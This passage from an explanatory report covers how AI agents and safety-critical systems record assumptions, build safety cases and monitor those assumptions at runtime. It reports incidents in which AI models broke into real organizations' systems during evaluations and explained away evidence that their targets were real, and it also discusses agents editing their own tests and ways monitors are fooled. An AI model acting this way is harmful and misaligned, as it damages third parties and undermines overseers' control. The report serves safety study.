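| Live data is safe | {N}, {T} | {N} | {N} |
| A mistake could be undone | {B} | {B} | none |
| The deletion is acceptable | {N, B}, {T, B} | {N, B} | none |

Someone reads the token's settings and finds that the token can access the whole account, so the program removes every set that contains T. The deletion is still acceptable, but the safety of live data now depends entirely on a name. Then someone reads that the provider stores backups inside the volume, so the program removes every set that contains B. The deletion now has no support, but the first two conclusions still do. The agent does not have to repeat any of its reasoning.

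The same bookkeeping handles conflicts. If an inventory lists the volume under production, the name and the inventory cannot both be accurate. The program records this pair as inconsistent and removes any set of assumptions that contains both. It cannot determine which is wrong, but it shows that someone should check.

Labels can become very long, since 20 assumptions have more than a million possible combinations. A bigger difficulty for language-model agents is that the program needs a correct record of which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Experiments by Turpin and others showed that a model's written reasoning may not provide that record.

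### Assurance cases

An *assurance case*, also called a safety case, covers more than the other records because it includes the reasons for believing that the evidence is sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or an operating record can support each of them. Diagram languages such as Goal Structuring Notation have separate symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

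Some cases also list *defeaters*, which are known reasons for doubt. A defeater may concern the claim, the quality of the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The table reconstructs what part of a case for Ariane 5 might have contained.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The inertial units will supply valid data on Ariane 5 |
| Evidence | The same design worked on Ariane 4, and it passed its equipment tests |
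| Assumption | The horizontal bias will stay within the convertible range |
| Doubt about the claim | Both units run the same software and could fail together |
| Doubt about the evidence | No equipment test reproduced the sequence of a flight |
| Doubt about the inference | Ariane 5 follows a different trajectory |

The writers then have to resolve each doubt or explain why they accept it. Here, the last doubt leads directly to the calculation nobody made.

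### An entry in an agent's record

A working agent needs something shorter than an assurance case. The following entry, with invented details, combines the useful parts of all four forms.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement | Volume 7 belongs only to the staging environment |
| Source | Cloud provider's inventory, read at 14:02 |
| Confidence | 98%, because an audit found 2 errors in 100 inventory entries |
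| Dependent actions | Delete, resize or detach volume 7 |
| Test | Look up the volume's identifier and list every service connected to it |
| Expiry | 14:07, or earlier if anyone changes the configuration |
| Response if false | Cancel these actions, keep the volume and notify the engineer on call |

The source field records whether the agent looked the statement up or guessed it. The confidence figure gives the 2% failure probability used for this assumption in the bound on harm. Like de Kleer's labels, the list of dependent actions lets a program find everything that is affected when the statement fails.

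Each assumption needs an expiry time because a true statement can become false, as happened when the email agent lost its instruction to wait. The test and the response should be specific enough for a separate program to carry them out. A runtime monitor can then repeat the test, and a tool can block a deletion until the test passes.

Writing a ten-line record of assumptions for every file that an agent opens would take more work than it saved. It makes sense to write these records only for actions that are hard to reverse, although this assumes that those are the dangerous ones.

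### AssumptionMiner: extracting assumptions from code

People rarely write down the assumptions they do not notice making, including when they write prompts for models. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) tests whether a language model can record them instead. Wu calls an assumption *implicit* if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the prompt but produced code that behaves differently.

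In one example, the prompt is for a system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The resulting code hashes passwords with MD5, which is no longer secure. It also keeps sessions in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts. The prompt required neither choice, and an ordinary functional test would not detect either.

This concept is broader than an assumption about safety. It covers design choices that could go either way, such as whether a function returns a number's position or its value, as well as statements about the world that may be false, such as "the caller never passes an empty list".

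AssumptionMiner first obtains code from a model, then prompts a model to list every decision in the code that the original request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. Each record contains a category, description, reason, alternatives, confidence score and severity level. Because the list is extracted from finished code, a different model can produce it, and a developer can compare it with the code. This makes the list easier to check than a model's account of its own reasoning.

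Wu groups the assumptions into six categories. The benchmark has 180 short Python tasks, 30 of them new and 150 from two older test sets. Every task contains at least two implicit assumptions, and the average is 3.8.

| Category | Example of a question left open | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Can the list be empty? | 86% |
| Error policy | Does a failure raise an exception or return a default? | 81% |
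| Performance | Does the program save time or memory? | 76% |
| Data format | Does the function return a position or a value? | 75% |
| Persistence | Does the data survive a restart? | 4% |
| Security | How does the program store passwords? | 3% |

GPT-4o compiled the reference list of 676 assumptions. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the entries for the 30 new tasks and agreed that 110 of the original 111 were valid. Nobody has checked the other 567 in this way.

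The evaluation uses the F1 score, which combines the share of reference assumptions that the extractor found with the share of its findings that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. Under the lenient rule, a finding counts as correct if the reference list for that task contains an assumption of the same category. The strict rule also requires the two descriptions to be similar enough to concern the same decision.

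| Extraction method | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments only | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Qwen 32B and DeepSeek combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o (also compiled the reference list) | 0.884 | 0.806 |

A program that ignores the code could match the combined models' lenient score. If it always reported one assumption from each of the four common categories, it would make 720 reports, and the category shares above imply that about 572 would count as correct. Its F1 would be 2 × 572 / (720 + 676), or 0.82. The strict score is therefore the informative one, and Wu concludes from it that finding the exact decision is far from solved. The strict rule is also imprecise, since its similarity threshold agreed with human judgment on only 24 of 30 test pairs.

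The models did worst on the categories with the most serious consequences. No model scored above 0.54 on security assumptions under the lenient rule, although the benchmark has only five such assumptions. The models sometimes reported security measures that the code did not contain, such as tokens that expire after an hour. A false entry like this is worse than a missing one if a reviewer relies on it.

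AssumptionMiner also links each assumption to the lines of code that implement it. When a developer changes an assumption, it prompts the model to rewrite only those lines. This changed less of the code than editing the whole program in one step, with an average edit distance of 0.244 against 0.306 (0 means no change). But only 83% of the revised programs compiled, compared with 100% for the other methods. The main cause was that revising one assumption could break the code for another. For instance, replacing MD5 with a safer method could break the part that handles a wrong password. De Kleer's labels record dependencies of this kind, but AssumptionMiner does not link assumptions to one another.

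All the models in the test date from 2024, so current ones may extract assumptions more accurately. Wu has not yet studied whether developers who see the list make better decisions. The six categories also do not include the operating environment, so an assumption like "this volume belongs to staging" does not clearly fit any of them.

### Assumptions as security artifacts

Attackers are another reason for organizations to keep such records. In *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), Josiah Dykstra of the defence research company RTX BBN Technologies argues that attackers exploit what defenders do not understand about their own systems. If a security agent recognizes suspicious activity by a few fixed signs, an attacker can avoid those signs. The agent's software may still work as designed, but the assumption that attacks show those signs is no longer true.

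No organization can fully understand a large system that writes and modifies software. Dykstra therefore proposes six conditions that make partial understanding accountable:

- People state its scope and its assumptions.
- Others can inspect the evidence.
- A named person or role is responsible for it.
- A list shows what remains unknown.
- The people who need the information can act on it.
- Someone updates it when the system changes.

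Under this proposal, assumptions become "first-class security artifacts", which people review, monitor and withdraw like other parts of a security system. An agent's authority should shrink when the assumptions behind it become doubtful.

Dykstra also warns against letting an agent control the evidence about its own work. A coding agent can change the tests along with the code, and a defence agent can change what the logs record. For the sample entry above, a separate program should therefore look up the volume and store the result where the agent cannot edit it.

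Two measurements would show whether the records work. *Evidence linkage* measures whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. *Invalidation latency* measures how long a system takes to detect that something it relied on is no longer true. An auditor could measure it by changing a tool's permissions without warning and timing how long the system takes to suspend the affected actions. Seven minutes might be fast enough for a monthly report, but it would be too slow to stop something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

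The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it does not show how short this delay can be in practice. It also proposes recording only critical assumptions, not every background belief. This is sensible, but the Ariane engineers had to be similarly selective about which variables to protect, and they chose wrongly.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt assurance cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four main arguments that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Each depends on different assumptions. The first, for example, requires that testing revealed everything the model can do.

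Most of this work concerned deployment, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents caused incidents during training and evaluation, including the July attack on the software company Hugging Face. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for its results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

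According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague outside the drafting team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan to pause all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the case. Such a pause is like the retraction in the deletion example, with training runs as the dependent actions.

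The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment of a finished model, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has already introduced and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Some of the assumptions behind such a case soon proved doubtful. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after a model briefly gained internet access through a misconfiguration. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, with additional safeguards and no internet access. Later that month, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities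 in OpenAI's internal system. Their findings support outside testing, but a containment argument written for the restart would not have covered these vulnerabilities.

### The charge of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a matter of filling in documents. The developers of Ariane 5 also relied on a record of success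 instead of an analysis.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion. She recommended that they look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that most publications on safety cases explain how to write them and offer little evidence that they work.

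Similar doubts apply to AI companies. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in an October essay that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he attributes the problem to the culture rather than to a missing rule. A safety case written under the same deadlines could have the same weakness.

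Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case for the Nimrod would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping the method but calling the documents "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having people who know the aircraft prepare them. His finding only partly supports the method, because it shows what a good case could have done but not how often organizations produce one.

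Defeaters and dissent reports respond to Leveson's first criticism by making someone responsible for finding faults. Their value depends on whether that person can delay a run without harming their career. OpenAI's guidelines give the veto to senior leaders, who also answer for the company's progress. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the plan might not be enough even if OpenAI really implemented all of it, but that it would then be "miles ahead" of existing practice.

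Outside review offers more independence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence for the second and third claims depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if monitors can miss the reasoning behind it.

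*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes limits on the assessors' independence. The assessors get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may state how these removals affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess.

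## Checking assumptions while the system runs

A runtime monitor can be a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a limit, or a statistical test that runs for months. Engineers add monitors because checks at design time cover only the conditions people expected.

### From a written statement to an alarm

Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues built monitors for drones that follow automatically generated plans, described in *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*. In one mission, a drone searches for a missing person. A planning program divides the area into square cells and computes a strategy guaranteed to complete the search if certain assumptions hold.

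Some of these assumptions are explicit, meaning that the planner's mathematical model contains them, such as the assumption that the camera responds to a request before the drone leaves the cell. Others are implicit, such as the assumption that a photograph shows the whole cell. The model cannot represent this one because it records which cell the drone is in but not the angle at which it is flying. If the photographs miss part of the area, the drone still finishes its plan and reports that it found nobody. Zudaire and colleagues call this a *silent mission failure*, because the user cannot tell it from a successful search.

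Turning the implicit assumption into an alarm takes four steps.

1. **Choose an observable sign.** The drone does not measure which patch of ground a photograph shows, but it does measure its own position, altitude, roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward or backward tilt).
2. **Write the condition.** While the camera is taking a picture, the drone must be within 1 m of its target point and above 8 m, with a roll and pitch of less than 0.0523 radians, or 3 degrees.
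3. **Evaluate it on the data stream.** A filter smooths the noisy readings. The monitor then tests every reading between the request and the camera's answer, because a cheap camera can take several seconds.
4. **Pass on the verdict.** The monitor writes any violation to a log, or sends it to the flight controller or the planner.

The limits in the second step follow from geometry. The drone flew at 8.5 m over cells 4 m wide. A 3-degree tilt moves the centre of the picture about 0.45 m on the ground, while a 20-degree tilt moves it 3.1 m, which is outside the cell. The condition is deliberately stricter than the assumption, so it will sometimes raise an alarm for a photograph that did cover the cell.

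A verdict can be true, false or unknown. The verdict on the explicit assumption that the camera answers before the drone leaves is unknown from the moment of the request. It becomes true if the answer arrives first and false if the drone leaves first. If the position signal drops out, it stays unknown. A monitor with only two verdicts has to count unknown cases as true or false. The coverage condition, for example, counts as true whenever the camera is idle, so a drone that never took a photograph would not violate it. The monitor for the explicit assumption has to detect a request that goes unanswered.

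Monitors can contain errors too. The simplified code that Zudaire and colleagues print compares the signed roll angle with 3 degrees, so a steep roll to one side would pass the check. A later version, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* by Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, uses the absolute value.

The team flew the search mission with a small real drone over 116 cells. The monitors used less than 13.4 MB of memory and revealed violations after the flight. Two further missions ran in a simulator, where a fixed-wing aircraft patrolled three locations while the wind grew stronger. In these missions, the monitors simulated the flight path ahead to predict violations. When the predicted distance from the target rose above 100 m, the system kept computing new routes until it found one that would arrive correctly. Later the wind became too strong,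 and the aircraft returned to its launch point.

These flights show that the method works on cheap hardware, but not how often it would miss a violation, because Zudaire and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Rushby's case for certification at runtime

Certification is a judgement that using a system in a given setting poses no unacceptable risk. Regulators traditionally make it before deployment, based on a finished design. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), the computer scientist John Rushby argued that monitors should supply some of the evidence during operation, alongside the earlier checks. He reasoned that those checks had become good enough for accidents to be rare under expected conditions, so the remaining danger lay in unexpected ones. He thought violated assumptions would be the main cause of software failure.

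Rushby proposed writing the central argument of an assurance case as a theorem stating that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, system S meets requirement R. Engineers can then look for evidence that each assumption is true, work out what would follow if it were false, and in some cases generate a monitor for it automatically.

His proposal also helps to decide what to monitor. Developers test flight software so thoroughly against its detailed requirements that monitoring those requirements again would add little. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between tanks, and the system put the one it rated healthier in control. Both had known faults, and the one in control could not send commands to the pumps. The backup systems did not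 start because the computers indicated that at least one of them had not failed.

A monitor that checked the computers' detailed requirements would have missed this, because the requirements themselves were wrong, but one that checked what the aircraft needs could have caught it. The condition it checks must include a deadline. While the pumps are idle, a monitor cannot tell whether "the pumps eventually move fuel" is false, because they may still do so later. Rushby's example is that the pumps should activate at least once an hour, which becomes false as soon as an hour passes without pumping.

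### Confidence that a safety guarantee still holds

Many assumptions concern quantities that a system cannot observe directly, such as the true distance to an obstacle, so a monitor can give only a probability that each assumption holds. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed combining these probabilities into one figure for the whole system.

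Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Engineers have proved mathematically that it will neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle, given six assumptions:

- The vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts.
- Its estimate of the distance to an obstacle has a bounded error.
- Its estimates of its distance and heading relative to the pipeline have bounded errors.
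- It misses no obstacle.
- It reports no obstacle that isn't there.

The proof shows that harm is impossible while all the assumptions hold, so P(H|A) is zero and the earlier bound on harm, P(H) ≤ P(H|A) + P(not A), becomes P(H) ≤ P(not A). The probability of safety is therefore at least the probability that all the assumptions hold.

The bound is tighter if it leaves out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. The assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant when the vehicle has detected an obstacle, and the assumptions about false reports and obstacle distance are irrelevant when it has detected none. (The formula in the paper swaps missed and false obstacles, but the paper's explanation makes the intention clear.) If the assumptions were independent and each had a confidence of 95%, their combined confidence would be 74% for all six but 81% for the four that matter when no obstacle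 has been detected.

The team developed the combination rule and tested it in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). When two assumptions must both hold, the simplest rule multiplies their confidences:

combined confidence = M₁ × M₂

When two assumptions must both hold, their monitors' confidences are multiplied, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This rule is exact if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. When one of two redundant sensors is enough, the corresponding rule is 1 − (1 − M₁)(1 − M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are the monitors' confidences for each sensor.

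Ruchkin and colleagues warn that treating assumptions as independent may stop being cautious when their violations share a cause. This is a serious problem for redundant parts. If two sensors each work 90% of the time, assuming independence gives a 99% chance that at least one works, but if fog always disables both together, the chance is 90%. When both assumptions must hold, a shared cause instead makes the independence estimate overly cautious. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives 81%, but if the two always fail together, both hold 90% of the time.

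The paper also proves bounds on the error of the product. These bounds hold only if, among other conditions, the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known, and each monitor's output contains all the relevant information about its own assumption. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, the bound on overconfidence is loose. A combined confidence of x guarantees only that the true probability is at least x², so it is at least 81% when the combined confidence is 90%, and at least 25% when it is 50%.

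The experiments used two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In one, a standard test problem, an underpowered car had to gain speed on one hillside to reach the top of the other within 110 steps. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam. Each system had two monitors. One estimated whether the vehicle was in a condition that the proof covered, by tracking many possible states and giving more weight to those that matched the observations. The other tested whether recent observations were consistent with the model of the vehicle's motion.

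The researchers calibrated the monitors on half of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. The table shows how well the confidences predicted whether the system would stay safe.

| Method | Car: ECE / AUROC | Underwater vehicle: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the vehicle's state | 0.285 / 0.70 | 0.111 / 0.80 |
| Monitor of the motion model | 0.241 / 0.67 | 0.239 / 0.66 |
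| Product | 0.129 / 0.78 | 0.107 / 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 / 0.74 | 0.188 / 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 / 0.76 | 0.079 / 0.83 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.328 / 0.76 | 0.140 / 0.92 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, although it was only negligibly better calibrated for the underwater vehicle. The last two methods have an advantage because they learn from data that record both monitors together. The product needs no such data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

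When an assumption was broken, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%, so an alarm that correctly detected a broken assumption would sometimes warn of a failure that didn't happen.

The researchers also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalizing overconfidence during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but nearly tripled its calibration error, from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, it barely changed the overconfidence, because one monitor became more cautious on average but less so when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning and not to make the final decision about safety. That seems right, especially because their error limits cover only two assumptions and a real system may have dozens.

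### Checks that take months

Some assumptions are about rates, so no single observation can show that they are false. For example, a safety case may rely on a handbook figure for how often a sensor fails. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, compare such figures with failures in use. Their method starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that cause a hazard. It identifies the components that matter most, calculates how high each one's failure rate could rise before the hazard becomes too likely, and links that limit to the part of the safety case that depends on it. If the observed rate passes the limit, engineers have to review the fault tree and the linked argument.

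In a hypothetical example, a factory vehicle cannot detect obstacles if its controller or both of its sensors fail. Engineers test all three parts every 1,000 hours and accept a failure probability of 0.001 for obstacle detection as a whole.

| Part | Assumed failures per million hours | Failure probability between tests | Highest acceptable rate per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor | 10 | 0.01 | 90 |
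| Controller | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

The total failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001, or 0.0002, which is well within the target. Any one part could fail nine times as often as assumed and the system would still meet the target, if the other rates stayed the same. But two sensors of the same model will probably share any error in the handbook. If both fail five times as often as assumed, each is still within its own limit, but the total rises to 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.0001, or 0.0026, which is above the target. The method would not detect this because it changes one component at a time.

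Low failure rates also take a long time to check. By the rule of three, it takes 300,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a sensor fails at most 10 times in a million hours. That is about four months for 100 vehicles in continuous use. In the example by Jaradat and Punnekkat, the control system's rate has an upper limit of 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour. Confirming that would take about 880 billion failure-free hours, so in practice the figure will remain an assumption.

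A *safety performance indicator* applies the same idea to other claims in a safety case. It is a measured quantity with a limit, chosen so that crossing the limit casts doubt on a particular claim. If a safety case includes the claim that a driverless shuttle gives cyclists enough room, the indicator could be the number of times per 10,000 km that the shuttle passes a cyclist at less than 1.5 m. For the agent in the deletion example, it could be the share of inventory entries that turn out to be wrong, which the agent recorded as 2%. An ordinary performance figure, such as average journey time, is not tied to a safety claim. An indicator is most useful if it measures events that are more common than accidents, because waiting for accidents is slow and gets people killed.

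The earlier limits on error rates hold only while new cases resemble the calibration data. The betting test for error rates needs the outcome of every action, but a related test for such drift needs only the scores. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far. Under exchangeability, the new score has a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth. The stake starts at 1, triples whenever a score lands there, and is multiplied by 7/9 otherwise. This bet is fair because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so under exchangeability the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the data have changed.

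How quickly the test raises an alarm depends on the size of the change. If 40% of new scores land in the top tenth, the stake typically reaches 20 after about ten cases, but if only 20% do, it takes about 160. A long normal period also delays the alarm because the stake shrinks. After 100 normal cases it has typically fallen to about 1/100,000, and the larger change then takes about 50 cases to detect instead of ten. Restarting the test regularly avoids this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. An alarm does not identify which assumption failed, and the test cannot detect a change that does not affect the scores.

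### What monitors miss

A running system cannot observe whether some of its assumptions hold. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth in Australia made a series of violent movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. Rushby points out that a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because a system cannot always tell which of its components are faulty.

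One alternative is to look for behaviour that differs from normal. Security software often learns what is normal by analysing a program's code. Rushby explains that this would not work here because a model derived from code that contains the false assumption would contain it too. He recommends learning normal behaviour from tests instead. However, the monitor may then raise an alarm in any situation that the tests did not include, even a harmless one.

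A false alarm can be dangerous if the system acts on it. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to regain control of an Airbus A300 when their displays went blank. The display software had correctly measured a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, but treated it as implausible and reset itself. Its check was based on the assumption that an airliner never rolls that fast, which was false in the emergency, when the pilots most needed their instruments.

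False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Suppose an assumption fails in one case in 1,000, and a monitor detects 99% of failures but also raises an alarm in 2% of normal cases. About 95% of its alarms will then be false, so an operator who dismisses every alarm will nearly always be right but will miss the real failures.

Detection can also come too late, as it could easily have done in the nine-second PocketOS deletion. For an irreversible action, the check has to finish before the action starts. Predicting a violation gives more time, as in the drone simulations, but the prediction depends on a model of the aircraft and the wind, and that model may also be wrong.

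An attacker can cause all these problems deliberately. The drone's monitor uses the same position readings as its flight controller, so false readings could make the drone appear to be above its target when it is elsewhere. An attacker can also stay just within known limits, or trigger so many alarms that the operators switch the monitor off. A monitor is harder to deceive if it has its own source of data that the attacker cannot influence.

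### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests, in which a model has to find secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

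Because of a misunderstanding between them, Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment, both wrongly assumed that the environment had no internet access. Anthropic also told the models this in each prompt. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

Three models gained access to real organizations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application.

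Many signs contradicted the assumption, but the models explained most of them away.

| Sign | How the model explained it |
|---|---|
| The environment could reach sites across the internet | It was a replica of the entire internet (research model) |
| The target was a real company | The company must be part of the exercise (Opus 4.7) |
| Genuine security certificates protected the connections | The model did not recognize the issuers, so they must be fake (Mythos 5) |
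| The computers showed a date in 2026 | The date proved that the environment was staged (Mythos 5) |
| Outside systems began to install the package | They were scripted actors in the test (Mythos 5) |

The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

No monitor raised an alarm. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The assumption had therefore been false for about six months before anyone detected it. A single successful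 connection to an outside address would have been enough to disprove the assumption.

Anthropic has also corrected its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. Clearer evidence hardly changed the model's actions until it became unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased and the behaviour as reckless. The false assumption about the network made the harm possible, but it does not fully explain what the models did.

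The company paused external security tests of unreleased models while it introduced new checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as a single layer of defence. Anyone who tests such a model without the usual safeguards should now do the following:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
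- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment turns out to have internet access, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to misread evidence of that access.

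Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. It reports that the monitors that block actions in real time reliably catch such behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and repeated the model's mistake of treating the environment as simulated. A program that only checks for outside connections avoids this problem because it doesn't read the model's reasoning.

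People can also fail to act on a correct warning. In separate checks of its training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The new monitors' favourable results are weak evidence because Anthropic ran the tests itself and already knew what the monitors had to find. METR will investigate all four incidents independently under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it access to transcripts and employees.

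## Choosing whether to act, verify, ask or stop

Even with a perfectly calibrated probability of error, an agent also needs to consider how much harm an error would do before deciding what to do next. Suppose an agent proposes a web search and a bank transfer of €1,000, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. Repeating a wrong search costs about a cent, but a wrong transfer may lose the whole €1,000. The average loss is about 0.2 cents for the search and up to €200 for the transfer, but a rule based only on the probability of error would treat the two actions alike.

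Several agent designs use a confidence threshold to decide when to reconsider an action. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent states its confidence in each action and reconsiders if it falls below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tested this design on household tasks, online shopping and research questions, where a wrong step mostly wastes time. If an agent can also move money, a single threshold strict enough to make it reconsider a risky transfer would also delay every search.

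### The expected-loss rule

Decision theory offers a better rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest total of

remaining probability of error × loss if the action is wrong + cost of checking + cost of interrupting a person.

Suppose an automatic check costs €1 and catches half of all errors, while a person's review costs €5 and catches 95% of them. For the transfer, the average cost is €200 if the agent acts at once, €101 if it runs the automatic check and €15 if it asks for a review, so it should ask for the review. For the search, acting at once costs an average of 0.2 cents and every alternative costs at least €1, so the agent should act at once.

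Stopping is another option, but it loses the value of the unfinished task. If the formula left out this loss, stopping would always score best, because it carries no risk of a wrong action.

### When a question is worth asking

The *value of information* is the improvement in a decision that an agent can expect from learning something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from the decision theory of the 1960s to language-model agents. Let V(b) be the expected result of the best action under the agent's current beliefs b. Each possible answer y to a question has a probability P(y) and would change the beliefs to b_y. The value of the question is

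Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b),

and the agent should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking.

A question has no value if the same action is best whatever the answer, because averaging that action's expected results over all the answers gives its expected result before the question. So a question is worth asking only if at least one answer would change the action.

For example, a traveller writes "cancel my Thursday ticket" but has two tickets for Thursday. The agent is 80% sure she means the morning one. Cancelling the wrong ticket would cost €200, while answering a question would take time worth €5 to her.

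| Situation | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| She always answers correctly | €40 | €5 |
| She answers wrongly 5% of the time | €40 | €15 |
| She answers wrongly 20% of the time | €40 | €45 |
| She always answers correctly, and a mistake costs only €10 to undo | €2 | €5 |

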